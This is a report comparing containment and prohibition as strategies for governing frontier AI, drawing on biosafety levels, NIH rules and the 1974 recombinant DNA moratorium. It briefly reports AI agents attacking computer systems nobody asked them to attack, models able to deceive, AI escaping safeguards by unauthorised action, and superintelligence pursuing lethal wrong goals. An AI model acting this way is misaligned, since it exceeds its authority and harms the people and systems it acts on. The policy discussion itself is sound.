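# Containment or Prohibition as a Long-Run Strategy for Capable AI

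## Permitting dangerous work under safeguards, or forbidding it

Containment and prohibition are two strategies for governing research that could do great harm. Containment permits dangerous work if the safeguards match the hazard, so work that could cause a worse accident requires thicker walls and stricter procedures. Prohibition forbids a class of work regardless of the safeguards. Biologists have worked under both for half a century. People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) now argue over which should govern the most capable AI systems, and many cite biology as the precedent.

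The phrase "AI control" has two meanings in that argument. Engineers use it for technical methods for supervising a model that may misbehave, such as having a second model check its output. In the comparison with biology, it means governance, which covers who may build which systems, on what conditions, and who checks.

### A range of regimes

The standard example of containment is the system of four biosafety levels. Each level is a set of laboratory practices, equipment and building features, and a laboratory works at the level that fits the agent it handles. The plainest example of prohibition in biology is the international ban on biological weapons, which applies to a weapons laboratory however good its safeguards are.

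*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, adopts Valerie Bonham's distinction between moratoria, which are temporary, and bans, which are presumed permanent. A moratorium can be voluntary or ordered. Its exit condition is whatever people must show or agree before it ends, and they do not always write this down. In 1974 biologists voluntarily halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they understood the hazards better.

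A funding pause withholds public money, so privately funded work can continue. In 2025, for example, Executive Order 14292 suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" pending new rules. American oversight of biology has relied heavily on control of public funding. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) points out that many earlier schemes bound only government grantees and left much of the private sector to voluntary commitments.

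The boundary between these regimes is blurred, and a temporary halt can lead to either. The 1974 halt ended in containment. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975, and research resumed under restrictions that later became guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how the 2025 pause instead became a prohibition on federal support.

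The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the worst research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". But a project that only might become such research can still get federal money if an independent body reviews it and the researchers follow a plan to prevent that. The policy therefore uses containment for borderline projects. The ban itself is only presumed to be permanent, since officials must review the policy at least every four years.

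The two strategies differ in whether a better safeguard could ever lead to the work being allowed. They can be equally strict, because a permit that requires a safeguard nobody can build forbids the work as surely as a ban does.

### Recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and frontier AI

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining genetic material from different sources. A researcher uses an enzyme to cut a gene out of one organism's DNA, joins it to a small carrier molecule, and puts the result into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign gene when it divides and may make the protein that the gene encodes. Scientists worked out how to do this in the early 1970s. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* describes the hopes of the time, including artificially produced insulin and disease-resistant crops. According to Vermeer, the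 main fear was that a modified microorganism would spread and give people cancer.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The Wikipedia definition quoted in a forum post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, covers any genetic alteration that may enhance what a gene product does, including changes to how a microbe causes disease, how easily it spreads and which hosts it can infect. Researchers do such work to predict emerging diseases and to develop vaccines and treatments, and much of it is uncontroversial. The dispute concerns experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, and which of these are banned depends heavily on the wording of the rules. The U.S. Government lists seven outcomes, among them a pathogen that spreads more easily, infects new hosts, defeats a vaccine or resists drugs. Its ban covers any experiment that seeks, achieves or substantially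 risks one of these outcomes and also "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether an experiment meets that last condition.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Four years ago such models could hardly write a sensible line of code, and now they write most of the code at the big AI companies, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of those companies. By December 2026 the models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, sometimes in large groups. They also help to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) attributes a drastic acceleration since the summer to this process. It also describes a swarm of agents at OpenAI that attacked computer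 systems nobody had asked them to attack. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed five cases in which researchers used Anthropic's model Claude in work on modifying viruses, including work meant to make an avian influenza virus spread more easily between mammals. The virologist Kristian Andersen thought the alarm was an overreaction and described many of the examples as basic research with a scary name.

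### Leaks, drift and compliance

Three tests show whether either kind of regime is working. One is how often it leaks, meaning that the dangerous thing escapes its safeguards by accident, by theft or, for an AI system, by its own unauthorised action. This test applies to bans too, because samples of a banned virus can remain in old freezers and copies of a banned model can remain on backup drives.

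Compliance concerns who breaks the rules and how others find out. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from gene-edited embryos. His work violated China's regulations, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer considers the case a failure of governance, especially because other researchers knew about the work and did not stop him.

Drift, a change in rules or practice without matching new evidence about the hazard, is harder to see. From outside it can look identical to learning, since either can make a compulsory precaution optional. Telling them apart requires asking what people learned about the hazard between writing the rule and changing it. A laboratory is learning if it drops a precaution because experiments have shown that its organism cannot survive outside the flask. If it drops the same precaution because a rival works faster without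 it, that is drift, even if the organism later proves harmless. Rules can also drift towards strictness, for instance when a government tightens them after a frightening film.

Years without a disaster are evidence that the hazard is low, but weaker evidence than they seem. If the chance of a disaster is the same every year, ten years without one are still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a yearly chance of about 26 per cent, because 0.74 to the tenth power is roughly 0.05. Such a record therefore justifies loosening restrictions only a little.

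Drift need not be a mistake, either. For about two decades the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, then dismantled most of the controls in the late 1990s. Vermeer attributes the change to pressure from commerce, the courts, new legislation and a 1996 report in which the National Academies judged that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. The main change was that the controls had become more burdensome; encryption in an adversary's hands was about as troublesome as before. By the definition above, this was largely drift, and it was probably the right decision.

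### Comparisons between AI and biology

Vermeer compares AI with four earlier technologies, chosen mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from how governments and engineers governed them.

| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use (civilian and military) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
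| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets open to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The "no" for the military use of genetic engineering describes biotechnology policy at the time of the Asilomar conference, so it may surprise a reader today.

AI matches none of these precedents. It resembles genetic engineering in that private actors lead the work, look to national and international bodies for principles, and often warn of the risks themselves. But the end product of AI development is digital, chiefly the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them, whereas a cell culture is a physical object that an inspector can find in an incubator. Vermeer therefore recommends nuclear governance as the better guide if dangerous AI needs large resources and hardware that governments can monitor,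 and genetic engineering if AI becomes cheap while staying dangerous. Vermeer sees the Internet as a model only if the risks turn out to be minimal.

Vermeer is more definite about moratoria, judging that one on AI was "unlikely to succeed" without agreement among researchers about the risks. Recombinant DNA researchers were a fairly small community who agreed that the risks were real, even when they disagreed about what to do. AI researchers had no such agreement in 2024. Even many of the people who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause ignored it. The Harvard International Review notes that Elon Musk signed the letter and then started an AI company. It recommends "speed bumps" instead of a complete pause.

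The premise is now somewhat dated. By the end of August 2026, 1,370 employees of prominent AI companies had signed a statement warning that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Vermeer had acknowledged that a consensus on a serious risk might change the prospects of a pause. But the employees asked for global guardrails led by the United States, a term that could mean either containment or prohibition.

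In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, argues that AI developers are repeating the error of officials who funded gain-of-function research without adequate safeguards. He wants compulsory incident reports, speed limits and brakes, but firmly rejects a ban like the one on gain-of-function funding. He assumes that such research caused the COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin is still disputed. A forum post, *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, describes the opposite idea, campaigning for a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research as a rehearsal for banning dangerous AI. The post also mentions a vague memory that leading biosecurity people saw easier ways to make progress.

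In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Rasmussen (2026) retells the year's AI incidents as if they were viruses escaping from rival laboratories. She objects that virology works under institutional, local and federal rules, while AI companies regulate themselves. She sees biology as the example of containment that AI has yet to follow.

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the July policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy governs federal money and leaves privately funded work to later legislation. It therefore only partly answers sceptics of an AI ban, who used to ask why governments would forbid dangerous AI when they had not forbidden gain-of-function research even after a pandemic.

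### The case for each strategy

The case for containing AI starts from the claim that developers' choices affect how large the risk is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how developers train a model, how well they can examine its internal workings, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices make the risks very small. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. Carefully built systems would also be among the best defences against those built without such care.

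Another advantage of containment is that the permitted work teaches people how to make it safer. Amodei wrote in his September essay that slowing down in 2023 to study the dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, since the models of the day could not deceive or attack anyone to much effect. Present models can, and developers can learn from them. He therefore proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the companies, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and slow frontier development without halting it. Amodei runs a company that such laws would leave in business, so his argument needs close examination. People with no stake in AI make a similar argument about pathogens. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease and biosafety experts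 warn that curbs on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

Advocates of prohibition deny that any available safeguard matches the hazard. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that warns of extinction from AI. They argue that:

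1. AI does not stop at human ability, and systems of human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, which substantially surpasses people in every capacity.
2. A superintelligence would very likely pursue goals.
3. Those goals would very likely be the wrong ones.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, and with anything like present methods the expected outcome is human extinction.

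They think a sufficiently aggressive policy could still prevent this. If the argument holds, grading safeguards is pointless, because even the highest grade would not be enough. Learning from accidents fails too, because people have to survive an accident to learn from it. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, therefore wants governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reaches the same conclusion by elimination, because he thinks every other plan he knows of either ends with AI in charge or is at least as bad. The weakness of the case is that its middle steps are forecasts about systems nobody has built, and a reader who doubts any one of them has much less reason to accept a ban.

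*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that safe development draws on safety progress (the ability to develop new capabilities safely), risk evaluation, and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it). Containment relies on safety progress keeping up and on evaluation giving warning when it does not. Prohibition relies mostly on restraint. Containment also needs restraint, because it fails if a company finds its model unsafe but releases it anyway because a competitor is about to release one.

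Several proposals therefore combine the two. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a moratorium by a single company, which would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland disagrees with Amodei largely about time, estimating that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

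## How biosafety levels match safeguards to hazards

To contain an organism, scientists place it in a risk group, assess what they plan to do with it, and choose one of four biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4). A committee at the institution approves the project before it starts, and government inspectors visit laboratories that hold the most dangerous organisms. The main American reference is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the current version of a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH first published in 1984.

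### Risk groups

A risk group describes the organism. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, trace the four groups to a proposal that the safety researcher A. G. Wedum made in 1969. NIH, CDC and the World Health Organization (WHO) now define them roughly as follows:

- Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults.
- Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious, and prevention or treatment is often available.
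- Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease, for which prevention or treatment may be available. The risk to the community is low.
- Group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease, usually with no prevention or treatment. The risk to the community is high.

Groups 3 and 4 both include agents that cause lethal diseases, so deadliness alone does not put an agent in group 4. Classification also depends on the state of medicine, so a new vaccine could justify moving a virus to a lower group even if the virus had not changed.

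The published lists assume a healthy adult, and they are incomplete. In August 2026 NIH released a draft policy to replace its existing guidelines. Under the draft, printed in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), an organism missing from the lists for groups 2 to 4 does not automatically belong in group 1.

### From the organism to the procedure

A biosafety level is a set of safeguards that people choose for a particular piece of work. People often speak of "a BSL-4 virus", mistaking the level for a property of the virus. The mistake is easy to make because organisms are classified into risk groups, which also run from one to four. NIH describes risk groups and biosafety levels as "related but not equivalent", and the right level for a procedure can be higher or lower than the organism's risk group.

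The choice of biosafety level depends on a risk assessment of the organism, the planned work and any genetic modification. Work is more dangerous if it throws droplets into the air or involves needles, animals or large volumes. For a modified organism, assessors start with the risks of the unmodified parent and consider whether the change increases or reduces them. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, teaches its staff to set an initial level based on the agent's hazards and a final level only after examining the procedure.

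### What each level adds

Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The table follows the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), prepared by a committee of ABSA International, the biosafety profession's association.

| Level | Suitable work | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Training, a safety manual, gloves, hand-washing, a ban on eating and drinking, decontamination of surfaces and waste |
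| BSL-2 | Agents linked to human disease, with moderate risk | Limited access, an occupational health programme, and a biosafety cabinet (a ventilated enclosure) for anything that may splash or form an aerosol |
| BSL-3 | Agents that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Cabinets for all procedures with infectious material, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows into the room and not out of it, annual tests of the facility |
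| BSL-4 | Agents of frequently fatal airborne disease with no vaccine or treatment, and related agents whose risk of transmission is unknown | A sealed inner shell, airlocks, separate ventilation, air-supplied suits, a shower on leaving, decontamination of all waste before it leaves |

BSL-1 relies almost entirely on good work habits, and BSL-2 adds equipment that a laboratory can buy. From BSL-3 upwards, much of the protection comes from the building, so a laboratory cannot reach these levels just by training its staff better.

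The top two levels also differ in how much earthquake damage is acceptable. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, engineers can accept minor cracking in a BSL-3 laboratory if the inward airflow returns quickly, but they accept no permanent deformation in a BSL-4 laboratory. A parallel set of animal biosafety levels, ABSL-1 to ABSL-4, covers work with infected animals.

### One virus at several levels

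Hantaviruses show how much the procedure matters. Rodents carry them, and some cause a severe and often fatal lung disease in people. The manual's *Section VIII—Agent Summary Statements* gives different recommendations for different work with them:

| Work with hantaviruses | Recommended safeguards |
|---|---|
| Handling blood serum from a patient who may be infected | BSL-2 |
| Handling samples from wild rodents that may be infected | BSL-2 laboratory with BSL-3 practices |
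| Growing the virus in cell culture and purifying it | BSL-3 |
| Infecting rodents of a species that can carry the virus chronically | ABSL-4 |
| Housing infected rodents of a species known not to excrete the virus | ABSL-2 |

A diagnostic laboratory therefore works at BSL-2 with a virus that a research laboratory grows at BSL-3. The strictest conditions apply to the room where infected rodents are kept, because people can catch the disease by inhaling particles of the rodents' urine. If the rodents do not excrete the virus, the recommended level drops by two, although the virus is just as dangerous to anyone it infects.

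For a few agents, the rules leave much less to judgement. All work with Hendra and Nipah viruses, which have killed a large share of the people known to have caught them, requires BSL-4. NIH's draft would also require at least an enhanced form of BSL-3 for influenza viruses that contain genes from the 1918 pandemic strain, regardless of a local assessor's judgement.

The recommendations for Cedar virus, a much milder relative of Hendra and Nipah, show how a biosafety level can be lowered. Scientists who want to infect a new kind of animal with it should start at ABSL-3. If they show that the virus does not make that animal ill, and a risk assessment supports the change, they can move to ABSL-2. Because CDC and NIH named the required evidence before anyone had a reason to want the safeguard relaxed, an outsider can tell that such a change reflects new evidence rather than a gradual loosening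 of standards.

### The local committee

The scientist in charge makes the first risk assessment, and an institutional biosafety committee then makes its own. Under NIH's draft policy, the committee would need at least five members with suitable expertise, including at least two from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. If an institution works at BSL-3 or BSL-4, its biological safety officer must have a vote. Members may not review their own projects. Approval would last up to three years, and scientists would have to return to the committee before making any change that might affect the risk.

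Most committee members are therefore colleagues of the applicants, and on a committee of the minimum size the two outside members can always be outvoted. Publicity partly remedies this, since institutions must post the minutes of all committee meetings held since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

The draft would also give committees more power to relax safeguards. According to a table in NIH (2026) that compares the draft with the current rules, committees now need NIH approval before they lower containment for any project. Under the draft, they could lower it themselves for group 2 agents. NIH would still decide the first request for an agent in group 3 or 4, and the request would have to include supporting evidence, such as data showing that a modification had weakened the organism. Once NIH had approved lower containment for such an agent, committees could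 approve further work with it on the same terms.

NIH presents this part of the draft as "removing red tape for low-risk research". That reason concerns workload rather than any new finding about group 2 agents, so the change looks like a mild case of drift. But the same draft greatly expands what the rules cover, adding natural pathogens, toxins and prions. The current guidelines cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so an institution can leave research on an unmodified natural pathogen outside them.

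### Advice, funding conditions and law

The American system has three kinds of rule, and they bind different people. The manual is advisory, and CDC describes it as "not intended to be a regulatory document", while recognising that some people use it as one. It also changes slowly. CDC and NIH completed the fifth edition in 2009 and published the sixth in 2020. Potts, in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a presentation on the revision, describes revising the manual "as needed with no ongoing review".

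An institution that takes NIH money must follow NIH's guidelines, and the draft states that this includes work there that others fund. An institution that breaks the guidelines can lose its grant. A company that takes no NIH money does not have to follow them.

The law itself covers select agents, a list of organisms and toxins that could severely threaten the health of people, animals or plants. An interim rule in December 2002 introduced requirements for registration and security checks, and a final rule followed in March 2005 (Federal Register, 2005). CDC and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service jointly run the resulting Federal Select Agent Program. They regulate who may possess, use or transfer these agents, and can refuse, suspend or revoke a registration.

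The Federal Select Agent Program also covers private organisations. Of the 230 organisations on its register in 2024, 17 per cent were commercial and 5 per cent private. About three quarters of the 230 had BSL-3 laboratories, while only 3 per cent had BSL-4. The two agencies that run the programme carried out 196 inspections that year. They also vet individuals. In 2024, 8,902 people held active security risk assessments, and the programme denied access to 18 people.

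Even this law does not assign a biosafety level to each agent. The relevant federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 73.12 Biosafety*, requires a registered laboratory to write a biosafety plan that fits the risk of the agent "given its intended use", with procedures sufficient to contain the agent. The laboratory must review the plan and hold a drill every year, and must review the plan again after any incident. It "should consider" the manual when it writes the plan, but CDC helps to write the manual and carry out the inspections, so in practice a laboratory needs a good reason to depart from the manual's advice.

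A law that covers only listed agents has gaps. The manual marks anthrax, Hendra and Nipah as select agents but not hantaviruses, even though it recommends ABSL-4 for one kind of hantavirus experiment. A private company that took no NIH money could apparently run that experiment without federal registration. It would still be subject to import permits, general workplace safety law and any state rules, but the ABSL-4 recommendation would not be binding.

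### Certification in different countries

WHO published its first laboratory biosafety manual in 1983. More than forty years later, countries share the four levels but disagree about what belongs at each. Garbuglia and colleagues, at Italy's national institute for infectious diseases, report that no internationally harmonised scheme exists for certifying BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. Certification means verifying that a laboratory's airflow, filters, alarms, waste treatment and procedures meet defined requirements. Depending on the country, an engineer, an independent inspector, a national official or a member of the institution's own committee may do the checking.

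Their best example is the virus that causes Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, which WHO and CDC both place in risk group 4. For diagnostic work, France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom recommend BSL-4. The United States, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Slovenia and Georgia allow BSL-3, and Bulgaria, Turkey and Serbia recommend BSL-2. Some of this variation may be sensible, because laboratories can inactivate a sample before many kinds of test and then need less protection. But the risk of the same diagnostic work seems unlikely to differ enough between Italy and Serbia to justify a gap of two levels.

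Licence durations also vary between countries. Canada and the Philippines require laboratories to renew their licences every year and Australia every three years, while England, Germany, Luxembourg and Kyrgyzstan issue permanent ones. Of the 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory, 32 lack biosafety regulations, legislation or compulsory training.

ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risk, has existed since 2019. It covers risk assessment, training, incident records and threats from insiders, but includes no test of whether the building is sound. Governments generally do not require laboratories to meet the standard to get a licence, and some European countries have no accredited body that could audit a laboratory against it.

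There is no agreed count of BSL-4 laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues cite one survey that found 110 in 34 countries, a 2023 report that found 69 in 27 countries, including some still under construction, and a WHO figure of 43. Different dates and definitions probably explain part of the gap. For their review, they did not consult national authorities or analyse each country's laws in detail. They recommend an independent international body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could assess buildings, activities and maintenance budgets. Biology has no such body at present, so advocates of one for AI cannot copy it from there.

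### What the system presupposes

Choosing a level requires knowing the hazard in advance. Much of the evidence behind the risk groups comes from people who fell ill in outbreaks or laboratories. When the hazard is unknown, the system defaults to caution. BSL-4 includes agents whose transmission has not been measured but which are related to known deadly ones. Under NIH's draft, if a novel agent had no established risk group or containment level, a committee could not approve work on it until NIH had set one. For an organism built from several sources, assessors would have to assume at first that every sequence works as it did in its original host, and consider whether the combination might be more dangerous than any of its parts. These precautions still depend on knowing something about the agent's relatives or sources. AI developers, by contrast, often discover what a new model can do only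 by testing it after training, though some have modelled their safeguards on the biosafety levels.

The system also depends on physical barriers. Filters, airlocks, showers and waste treatment stop matter from escaping, and they work partly because a virus cannot study the airlock or persuade a technician to open it. They do not protect information, such as a model's weights. For the sensitive research data and pathogen inventories that high-containment laboratories hold, Garbuglia and colleagues point to a separate information-security standard.

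Finally, adequate safeguards must exist before work begins. Committees approve projects before they start, and choose from cabinets, suits and buildings that engineers have already designed and tested. For Hendra and Nipah viruses, the manual advises officials and laboratory managers to consider beforehand whether they need to work with the virus at all and whether their facility could contain it. BSL-4 is the highest level, so if an organism were too dangerous for it, a committee could only refuse the project.

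## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the rules that replaced it, 1973 to 1982

In 1976, NIH issued guidelines to replace the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. It had relaxed most of them by 1982, and local committees still apply the guidelines today.

### The letter of July 1974

The controversy started in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, a history by former NIH director Fredrickson (1991), Robert Pollack, who taught Mertz on a summer course, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and dropped the plan to put SV40 DNA into the bacterium.

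At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described a simple way to join DNA from any two organisms. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. Berg said the method "made it possible for anybody to do anything". According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists kept telephoning Berg for materials, and he found that many had not thought about the dangers of what they planned.

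The Academy set up a committee with Berg in the chair. Its letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

1. Building plasmids (small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance not found in nature.
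2. Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid.

The committee asked scientists only to think carefully before doing a third type of experiment, which joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Other work could continue. The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Either condition was enough, so research could resume behind good barriers even if nobody knew how dangerous the molecules were. The letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, which it did in October, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. James Watson, one of the signatories, had suggested the meeting, partly to keep the delay short.

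### Asilomar

The meeting ran for four days in February 1975. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) lists 150 attendees, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 members of the press and four lawyers. For most of the meeting, the scientists could not agree on which experiments were dangerous. On the last evening, the lawyers explained who would be liable if a laboratory accident hurt someone, which frightened the audience. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. Nearly everyone voted for it the next morning, but Watson, who had turned against the moratorium, voted no.

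Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk. They wanted standards to be strict at first and to change as methods improved and scientists learned more. They recommended deferring three kinds of experiments: those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, those using toxin genes, and large-scale work with organisms that could make harmful products. They based this deferral on the containment "presently available", so better safeguards could in principle allow the experiments to go ahead.

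The conference met the second of the letter's alternative conditions for ending the moratorium, partly by counting on future safeguards. Evaluating the hazards had proved "extremely difficult", according to the conference's statement, but there was now a prospect of new barriers, above all bacteria altered so that they could hardly grow outside a laboratory. Most of those bacteria did not exist yet, but the participants expected them "in the near future". The next day, NIH's committee adopted interim rules based on the statement.

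### Why the halt held

As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as "universally observed". Berg had used the same words in 2004, and *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on him for the claim. Nobody enforced the halt, so a quiet breach might have gone unnoticed. Still, no rival seems to have accused anyone of cheating, even though the method was cheap and the field was gossipy and competitive.

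Complying also required fairly little sacrifice. Few laboratories did this kind of work, and the people who led them knew one another. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who invented the easy method, had signed the letter. The halt covered only two types of experiment, partly because the signers wanted others to accept it. It lasted seven months, and everyone knew from the start that a meeting would decide what came next. Ambitious biologists could work on something else until then.

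The halt did not cover patents. In November 1974, three months before Asilomar, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques that Cohen and Boyer had developed. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that Berg already knew of the effort. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Stanford argued that owning the patent would help it control the technique safely, but Yi finds little evidence that it did, since safety rules were broken at Boyer's university during the race to clone the insulin gene. By November 1977 the question of patents had reached the director of NIH, whose analysis, *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (NIH, 1977), reviewed what policy the government should adopt for inventions it had funded.

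Restraint put some individuals at a disadvantage. Mertz had been close to cloning genes in bacteria in 1971 and stopped because of the hazard. Cohen and Boyer did their experiments in 1973 and got the patents. Yi argues that the suspended experiments made it harder to settle who had invented gene cloning. Anyone designing a moratorium for a commercial field would have to expect firms to worry about losing out in the same way.

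### Physical and biological containment

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Cancer Institute and one of the organisers of Asilomar, explains them in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1977). The guidelines required two kinds of barrier for every experiment.

Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good practice at P1 to an isolated, specially built facility at P4. CDC and NIH published similar biosafety levels eight years later.

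Biological containment was the newer idea. The researcher chose a host bacterium, and a vector (the DNA that carries the foreign gene into it), that would probably die or fail to spread if they got out. For work with *E. coli* there were three levels:

- **EK1** used K-12, a strain that biologists had kept in laboratories for decades, with standard vectors. K-12 does not usually settle in a healthy bowel. It does survive the journey through, and could pass its DNA to other bacteria on the way, so the guidelines called for plasmids that cannot arrange their own transfer.
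- **EK2** used bacteria or vectors that geneticists had deliberately weakened, for example by making them depend on unusual nutrients or die in contact with bile salts. Laboratory tests had to show that no more than about one in 100 million would keep the inserted DNA alive outside special conditions.
- **EK3** meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

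By January 1977 NIH had certified three EK2 systems, two of them based on a weakened strain called χ1776. It had certified no EK3 systems because nobody had submitted one.

Each barrier was there in case the other failed. If they failed independently, the chance of both failing would be the product of two small probabilities. But one careless person could defeat both at once by growing the wrong strain in an open flask.

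### Placing an experiment on the grid

The level of hazard depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. Singer gives these requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up all of an organism's DNA and puts the mixed fragments into *E. coli*:

| Source of the DNA | Physical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |
| Primate embryos | P3 | EK2 |
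| Other mammals, and birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 | EK1 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because its genes might work in people and because primate tissue might contain undetected viruses that infect people. DNA from embryos ranked lower because embryos were less likely to carry such viruses. DNA from bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* ranked lowest because the experiment would probably create nothing that had not already arisen in nature.

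A biologist looking for a particular bird gene would start at P3 and EK2. If the biologist first purified the fragment to 99 per cent and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, the guidelines allowed a reduction of one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. After isolating a single clone (a population of identical cells) and showing in detail that it was harmless, the biologist could continue at P2 and EK1. The rules specified in advance what the researcher had to show at each step, as the biosafety manual now does for Cedar virus.

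The same biologist working on a monkey gene would have needed one of the few P4 laboratories, because the alternative required an EK3 host and none existed. This was stricter than Asilomar, where participants had rated primate DNA a moderate risk, the second-highest of their four levels. Little new evidence of danger had appeared in the sixteen months between the conference and the guidelines. The guidelines' stated reason for high starting levels was that all the estimates of hazard were speculative, but by this report's definition the increase was still drift towards strictness.

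### What stayed forbidden

The guidelines also listed experiments that nobody should do at the time, whatever the laboratory:

- using DNA from the more dangerous classes of pathogen, or from certain tumour viruses
- deliberately cloning genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making plant diseases more severe or able to infect more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
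- giving a microbe resistance to a useful drug if it was not known to acquire that resistance naturally
- growing more than ten litres of an organism known to make a harmful product, unless NIH's committee made an exception.

Singer acknowledges the argument that P4 and strong biological containment together could hold most of these organisms. The guidelines deferred the experiments anyway, because a containment failure would do so much damage. That is an argument for prohibition within a system of containment. The British guidelines of the same year did not ban any experiment outright.

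At first the rules bound only researchers with NIH money. By January 1977 four other federal bodies, including the Department of Defense, had extended them to the researchers they funded. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the guidelines were not law, and companies were free to ignore them. Grace reports that companies mostly followed the rules, more carefully than many universities did, because they had more money for safety and more to lose from an accident.

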